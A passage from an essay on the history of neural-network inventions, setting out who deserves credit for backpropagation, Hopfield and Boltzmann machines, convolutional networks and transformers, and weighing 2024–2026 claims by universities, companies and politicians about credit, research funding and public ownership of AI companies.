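Schmidhuber's claims also show how much priority depends on how an invention is defined. If a shared calculation is enough to make the 1991 network a transformer, the control engineers of the early 1960s have a similar claim to backpropagation, because they also passed derivatives backwards through stages. But Schmidhuber gives the main credit for backpropagation to Linnainmaa, whose version worked for any pattern of connections. That is a reasonable definition, but an equally strict definition of the transformer would exclude the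 1991 network and date the invention to 2017.

### Who deserves credit for what

The table gives the most defensible division of credit for the five most disputed inventions.

| Invention | Priority | Demonstration | Transmission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | Linnainmaa, 1970, for the general method; Werbos, 1981–1982, for its use in neural networks | Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1985–1986 | Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams |
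| Hopfield network | Amari, 1972, for storing and recalling patterns; Hopfield, 1982, for the energy function | Hopfield, 1982 | Hopfield |
| Boltzmann machine | Hinton and Sejnowski, 1983; full learning method with Ackley, 1985 | Ackley, Hinton and Sejnowski on small problems; Hinton's Toronto group with a simplified version, 2006 | Hinton and Sejnowski |
| Convolutional network | Fukushima, 1979, for the layout; Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1985, for training shared weights by backpropagation | LeCun's group at Bell Labs, 1989–1998 | LeCun's group; Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012 |
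| Transformer | Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014, for attention in translation; Google, 2017, for the complete design; Schmidhuber, 1991, for a related linear method | Google, 2017 | Google, 2017 |

**Backpropagation.** The evidence for all three columns is good, because the papers have clear dates and the 1986 publications had an obvious effect. Who did what within Rumelhart's group is less certain, because most of the detail comes from Hinton's and Rumelhart's recollections, and Williams's part is poorly documented. Citation counts are also unreliable. The Honda Foundation reported more than 60,000 references to the technology. Schmidhuber says Google Scholar reached 55,000 for the 1986 paper by adding 28,000 citations of the book. Even the remaining 27,000 would make it one of the most influential papers in the field.

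**The Hopfield network.** Amari has a strong claim to have invented the basic associative memory. Kaoru Nakano also published one in 1972, but its units had three possible states instead of two. There is much less evidence about whether Hopfield learned anything from either of them. Schmidhuber argues that Hopfield's method of updating units one at a time makes little practical difference, but Hopfield's theoretical argument about energy depends on it.

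Schmidhuber points to a 1975 model of magnetism by David Sherrington and Scott Kirkpatrick as an uncited predecessor of the Boltzmann machine. That model has a similar energy function, but its connection strengths are random and fixed. The main contribution of Hinton, Sejnowski and Ackley was a rule for learning those strengths from examples, which the earlier model lacks, so their priority is fairly secure. The machine's importance is more open to dispute, since even the Academy wrote that it was at first "of limited use".

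LeCun "developed" convolutional networks in the sense that his group made them work on real data, but the word is misleading if it suggests that he originated the design. Fukushima had the layout ten years earlier, as the Academy acknowledged. The 1985 experiment with the letters T and C had already combined shared weights with backpropagation, though only on eight small shapes.

There is little evidence that Schmidhuber's 1991 work influenced the Google researchers who developed the transformer. The documented line of influence runs through the attention mechanism developed in Montreal, and the formal link to Schmidhuber's network was published four years after the transformer. This does not affect his priority for the linear method.

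## What universities, companies and countries claim, 2024 to 2026

Universities, companies and politicians use the history of AI to claim credit, to ask for research money and, more recently, to argue that the public should own part of the AI industry. Their arguments often combine three questions that can have different answers even for a single invention: who had the idea, who made it work on a large scale, and whether anyone now owes something to the people or institutions behind it.

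### Dartmouth's seventieth anniversary

In 2026 Dartmouth's AI website carried the slogan "AI was founded at Dartmouth". The college's admissions office wrote more carefully that the 1956 workshop coined the term "artificial intelligence" and "helped launch a field". This version fits the evidence better, since research on machine intelligence was under way in several places before the workshop.

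Dartmouth College held an anniversary conference in Hanover from 29 to 31 October 2026. The conference web page, Dartmouth's *"What Must Remain Human?" Conference*, credits the 1956 group with asking "the foundational question" of whether machines can solve problems once reserved for human minds. Turing had asked much the same question in 1950. The Rockefeller Foundation helped pay for both the 1956 meeting and the 2026 conference.

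The 2026 conference, unlike the 1956 workshop, was mainly about the effects of AI on people. Dartmouth's *Short Takes From the AI at 70 Conference* (2026) reports sessions on subjects such as teaching and national security. Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy and a former senior Pentagon official, argued at the conference that comparisons with nuclear arms control break down quickly. Governments can control scarce nuclear material and the knowledge needed to build a weapon, she said, but it is probably too late to control AI in the same way. A separate anniversary conference on 16 October, in Mountain View, California, was open only to Dartmouth students, staff, alumni and parents.

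### San Diego and Pittsburgh on Hinton's Nobel Prize

When Hinton won the Nobel Prize in 2024, two universities where he had worked in the 1980s published accounts of their part in his research. UC San Diego wrote that the PDP group "laid the foundation for the development of backpropagation", which Hinton later popularised with Rumelhart and Williams. This gets the order wrong, because Rumelhart worked out the method in early 1982, the same year the group planned its book, so backpropagation was part of the project from the beginning. The university could have made the stronger claim that Rumelhart derived the method there independently, although others had published it first.

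The San Diego article also introduces Terrence Sejnowski as a key figure at UC San Diego and the nearby Salk Institute. He was at Johns Hopkins when he developed the Boltzmann machine with Hinton.

Carnegie Mellon University's *Former CMU Faculty Geoffrey Hinton Awarded 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics* (2024) correctly places Sejnowski at Johns Hopkins. It also says that Hinton co-authored an influential paper on backpropagation "at CMU". He was teaching there when the paper came out, so this is accurate, but the article does not mention Rumelhart, Williams or San Diego, and a reader could easily conclude that the method came from Carnegie Mellon.

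Carnegie Mellon has a better claim to the Boltzmann machine, which also mattered more to the Nobel Prize. Hinton and David Ackley, two of the three people who developed its full learning method, were at the university. Yet the article gives the Boltzmann machine one sentence and leaves out Ackley. It puts more emphasis on another connection to the university, Herbert Simon, who was the only person besides Hinton to win both a Turing Award and a Nobel Prize.

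### Caltech's three claims

Clavin's article in Caltech's magazine, subtitled "How Caltech Research Paved the Way to Modern AI", makes three claims that differ greatly in strength.

The main one concerns the Hopfield network. Clavin traces the roots of ChatGPT to "biology-inspired models similar to" it. This is loosely true, but it would also be true of the perceptron. Language models depend on hidden units and backpropagation, which the Hopfield network lacked. The article mentions neither Amari's earlier associative memory nor the fact that Hopfield's 1982 paper gave Bell Laboratories as his second address.

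Caltech has a stronger claim to have helped build a research community. Hopfield taught a course on the physics of computation with the engineer Carver Mead and the physicist Richard Feynman, on and off from 1981 to 1983. In 1986 Caltech opened a graduate programme in computation and neural systems, which has since produced more than 150 PhDs. Yaser Abu-Mostafa, also at Caltech, started a workshop that led to the first NeurIPS conference in 1987. LeCun's digit network, the Toronto image network of 2012 and the transformer all appeared at later NeurIPS conferences.

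The third claim is that some aspects of graphics processors go back to early chip research at Caltech. Mead credits H. T. Kung with working out how a chip could multiply whole rows of numbers at once. But Kung was then at Carnegie Mellon, and his link to the claim is a talk at the first conference on very large-scale chips. Mead also says that Nvidia later "rediscovered" the idea, which would mean that Nvidia did not learn it from Kung or Caltech.

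### Did Japan spark the AI revolution?

In September 2026 the Tokyo company Sakana AI appointed Jürgen Schmidhuber as its chief scientific adviser. In its announcement, *The Next Frontier* (2026), the company wrote that Japan "did not merely participate in the AI revolution. It sparked it." The company cites Fukushima's neocognitron and Amari's work on associative memory as evidence.

Both men have strong claims to priority, but to call their work a spark, the company also needs to show that later researchers built on it. It can partly show this for Fukushima. LeCun's group compared its network to the neocognitron, and a larger network of the same kind won the 2012 image competition. But Fukushima had taken his own design from American experiments on cats. There is much less evidence that Amari's early work influenced the researchers who revived neural networks in the 1980s.

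Three months earlier, Schmidhuber and David Ha of Sakana AI had placed the origins of the AI boom in Munich in 1991. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless "sparked" means only "contributed something early". In the announcement, Schmidhuber himself calls Japan "a birthplace" of neural-network designs, which is much easier to defend. The company also has a practical reason to praise Japanese research, since it is trying to attract scientists to Tokyo.

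### Who employed the researchers, and who paid

Many accounts describe early AI as academic. Krikorian writes in *A massive government investment in academia can unlock the "unknown unknowns" of AI* that professors made the big breakthroughs from the 1950s onwards, in research labs and "not in technological office parks". The table compares this claim with sixteen steps between 1943 and 1986. Its information on Werbos's funding comes from the Technology Policy Institute's *Want AI Leadership?*, which attributes the money to the Defense Department's research agency.

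| Step | Where the researchers worked or studied | Who paid |
|---|---|---|
| McCulloch-Pitts neuron, 1943 | Universities of Illinois and Chicago | University of Chicago and Rockefeller Foundation, for the Chicago group |
| Turing's trainable networks, 1948 | National Physical Laboratory | British government |
| Hebb's theory of learning, 1949 | McGill | McGill, in part |
| Turing test, 1950 | Manchester | The university, with a Royal Society grant for its computing laboratory |
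| Logic Theorist, 1955–1956 | RAND; Carnegie Tech | Mainly the US Air Force, through RAND |
| Dartmouth workshop, 1956 (organisers) | Dartmouth; Harvard; IBM; Bell Labs | Rockefeller Foundation; IBM, Bell Labs and RAND for their own staff |
| Perceptron, 1957–1962 | Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory; Cornell | Office of Naval Research |
| Ivakhnenko's layered networks, 1965–1971 | State institute in Kyiv | Soviet government |
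| Amari's learning rule and associative memory, 1967–1972 | Japanese national universities | Japanese government, through the universities |
| Linnainmaa's backward method, 1970 | Helsinki | No grant recorded |
| Werbos's thesis, 1974 | Harvard | US Defense Department |
| Neocognitron, 1979 | NHK | NHK |
| Hopfield network, 1982 | Caltech; Bell Labs | National Science Foundation, in part |
| PDP models, 1981–1986 | UC San Diego; Carnegie Mellon | National Science Foundation; Office of Naval Research; National Institute of Mental Health; Sloan and System Development Foundations |
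| Boltzmann machine, 1983–1985 | Carnegie Mellon; Johns Hopkins | System Development Foundation |
| Backpropagation experiments, 1985–1986 | UC San Diego; Carnegie Mellon | Office of Naval Research; System Development Foundation |

In nine of the sixteen cases, everyone involved worked or studied at a university. The Logic Theorist, the Dartmouth workshop and the Hopfield network each involved a university and either RAND or a company. Turing's trainable networks, Ivakhnenko's networks and the neocognitron came from institutions other than universities. The perceptron is harder to classify because its laboratory, the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, belonged to Cornell University but was in a different city and was funded mostly by government contracts.

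Most of the people behind these steps can fairly be called academic, but the word describes their funding poorly. The US military paid for all or part of five steps, if the Technology Policy Institute is right about Werbos. The US government as a whole, including civilian agencies, contributed to six, and private foundations helped fund five. A different list of steps would give different totals.

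Even military and private funding are hard to separate. The System Development Foundation, which funded the Boltzmann machine, got its money from the sale of a software company that had split off from RAND in 1957. That company had grown out of the air-defence laboratory where Newell and Shaw printed their imitation radar maps.

Krikorian's claim is too broad. Cliff Shaw at RAND and Nathaniel Rochester at IBM were not professors in 1956. The Bell Labs researchers who later built the digit network and the Google researchers who built the transformer were not professors either.

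### The argument for public research money

Two Washington think tanks have used this history to argue for public funding, but of different kinds. *Federal R&D Funding Matters for U.S. AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), calls for more federal money for AI research. In 2021 a national commission recommended spending $16 billion on non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year, but the government spent about $3.3 billion. Private investment in AI passed $109 billion in 2024, but CSIS argues that it can't replace public money. New knowledge benefits many people besides those who pay for it, so companies spend less on early research than would be best for society and concentrate on turning existing knowledge into products.

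CSIS supports this with examples of early AI funded by agencies "like the National Science Foundation" and the National Institutes of Health, starting with the first AI program in the 1950s. If CSIS means the Logic Theorist, it is a poor example, because the Air Force funded that work through RAND. The money was still public, but the Air Force was buying research for its own purposes.

The economist Scott Wallsten argued in an article for the Technology Policy Institute that AI "grew out of fields nobody initially associated with AI". He therefore opposed proposals in 2025 to cut the budgets of the National Science Foundation by 55 per cent and the National Institutes of Health by 37 per cent. He doubted that the government needed to spend more on AI itself in a year when technology companies were expected to spend over $300 billion on it.

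The history of neural networks supports Wallsten fairly well. Linnainmaa was studying rounding errors, Werbos was forecasting political change, Rumelhart wanted to explain how people read, and Hopfield hoped to learn how the brain works. A programme limited to AI might have rejected all four. But targeted funding also produced results, since symbolic AI grew mostly from money that ARPA gave to AI laboratories.

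Neither argument shows how much a typical research grant achieves, because a history of successes leaves out the projects that led nowhere. That history does show that the benefits can take a long time to appear, as with the Navy's spending on the perceptron, which looked like a failure in 1970.

### The argument for open research

In October 2025 four leaders of Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) argued that the history of AI is "inseparable from the history of open science". They cited the publication of backpropagation and the free release of software and data, such as the ImageNet photographs. Companies now publish less. DeepMind, for example, has introduced six-month embargoes and stricter internal review of papers. The four proposed a network of university research centres on several continents that would share data, computers and staff.

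There is good evidence that openness helped. Hinton could program backpropagation in a weekend from a short set of equations, and his Toronto group trained its 2012 network on a data set that others had built and shared. But companies as well as universities shared their work. Stanford HAI's examples include the programming tools TensorFlow and PyTorch, which came from Google and Facebook. Google also published the design of the transformer, which its competitors then used.

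Openness was not enough either. Linnainmaa's 1976 paper on calculating derivatives backwards was available in English, but hardly anyone in AI read it. Researchers also had to recognise an idea's use and have computers fast enough to test it. Stanford HAI's proposal addresses the shortage of computers, which is now the more serious problem for universities. Stanford HAI could itself benefit from the plan.

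### Claims to a share of AI companies

The economist Mariana Mazzucato (2026) argues in *The state is America's biggest venture capitalist. Tesla and Solyndra prove it* that taxpayers took the early risks that made today's AI possible. Her main example is a 1970s Defense Department programme that funded speech recognition research at Carnegie Mellon, MIT and the Stanford Research Institute. She suggests that publicly funded institutions could keep shares, licences or ownership of data.

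Mazzucato compares this with two government-backed loans from 2009. The solar-panel maker Solyndra received $500 million and went bankrupt, while Tesla received $465 million and succeeded. The government bore the loss on Solyndra but had no share in Tesla's gains, because it was entitled to three million Tesla shares only if the company failed.

The best-known proposal for public ownership is a bill Senator Bernie Sanders introduced on 18 June 2026 to give the public half of the largest American AI companies. Each company would issue new shares to a public fund until the fund owned 50 per cent. A company with 100 million shares would create another 100 million, and an investor who had owned 10 per cent would then own 5 per cent. Sanders's office says in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that the fund could start by paying out 5 per cent of its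 value each year. That would be $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 per person.

The U.S. Senate bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, justifies its proposal by calling AI a public resource that gets its value from "humanity's collective intelligence". Its examples include books, songs, journalism, computer code and scientific research. In his newspaper article *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders made clear that he mainly meant the material companies use to train their models. The bill's findings do not mention the Navy, ARPA or any other funder of early AI. Jacobin's *The Case for Nationalizing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) goes further and argues that "the public built AI", but it too starts from the collective work of humanity.

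Interest in public stakes extends beyond the left. PYMNTS's *Both Left and Right in Washington Eye Public Equity Stakes* (2026) reports that President Trump had also expressed interest by June 2026. In July, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was reportedly floating the idea that leading AI companies should give 5 per cent of their equity to a US fund (Moon, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government…*, 2026).

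### Replies to the ownership argument

One reply is that private investors paid for the later and far more expensive stages, which is true of training large models. The International Center for Law & Economics' *The Fatal Conceit Gets a GPU Cluster* applies the same reasoning to data, arguing that information has little economic value until somebody does the technical and commercial work to make it useful. But how much a stage cost does not show how important it was. The backpropagation experiments cost almost nothing by today's standards, and today's models could not learn without the method.

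It is also hard to claim ownership of ideas that their inventors gave away. By the time Rumelhart was advised to patent backpropagation, its workings were already public. Even a US patent that he applied for in 1986 and received two years later would have expired in 2006, six years before the Toronto group's success with images. American research grants also didn't usually give the government a share of future profits. Since 1980, universities have been able to own patents on inventions they make with federal money, while the government keeps a free licence for its own use. Mazzucato's argument is therefore much stronger as advice for future contracts than as a claim on existing companies.

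The appeal to collective knowledge has a different weakness. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (2026) objects that nearly everything people make relies on earlier knowledge, so the same reasoning would justify taking a house or a refrigerator. UnHerd similarly found no clear line between AI and other industries. Sanders could answer that AI companies, unlike refrigerator makers, directly copy enormous amounts of people's work. That difference is real, but it supports paying the writers and artists whose work was copied more than it supports paying everyone equally. RadicalxChange accordingly separates "data equity", a stake for people whose work trains the models, from "public equity", a stake for society as a whole.

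Sanders also compares AI with oil, whose profits pay for an annual dividend in Alaska. But Alaska already owned most of the land where companies found the oil. Selling a barrel also leaves less oil for everyone else, while any number of companies can train models on the same scientific paper.

A Congressional Research Service report, described by IANS (2026), warned that the bill could also face constitutional challenges. The Volokh Conspiracy argues that taking half of a company's stock violates the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay for property it takes. LPE Project, which defends a tax paid in shares, replies that in 1929 the Supreme Court let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells.

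The history of an invention settles little about who owns it, as backpropagation shows. If payment went to those who had the idea, some of the money would go to Finland, where Linnainmaa published the general method. If it went to those who made the method work on a large scale, the recipients would include the University of Toronto and the AI companies themselves. If it went to those who funded the research, they would include the US Navy, a private foundation and Canadian taxpayers. None of these rules leads to equal payments for every American.

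People can still support public shares for reasons that would apply equally well if private companies had invented AI. Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, argue that citizens should have a say in how a handful of companies change their work and public life. They note that the US government already owns stakes in more than two dozen companies, including 10 per cent of the chip maker Intel. In 2025, Senator Mark Kelly proposed a fund that leading AI companies would pay into. His office argued that these companies depend on skilled workers, energy and water, and risk losing public support if they do not help pay for these resources.
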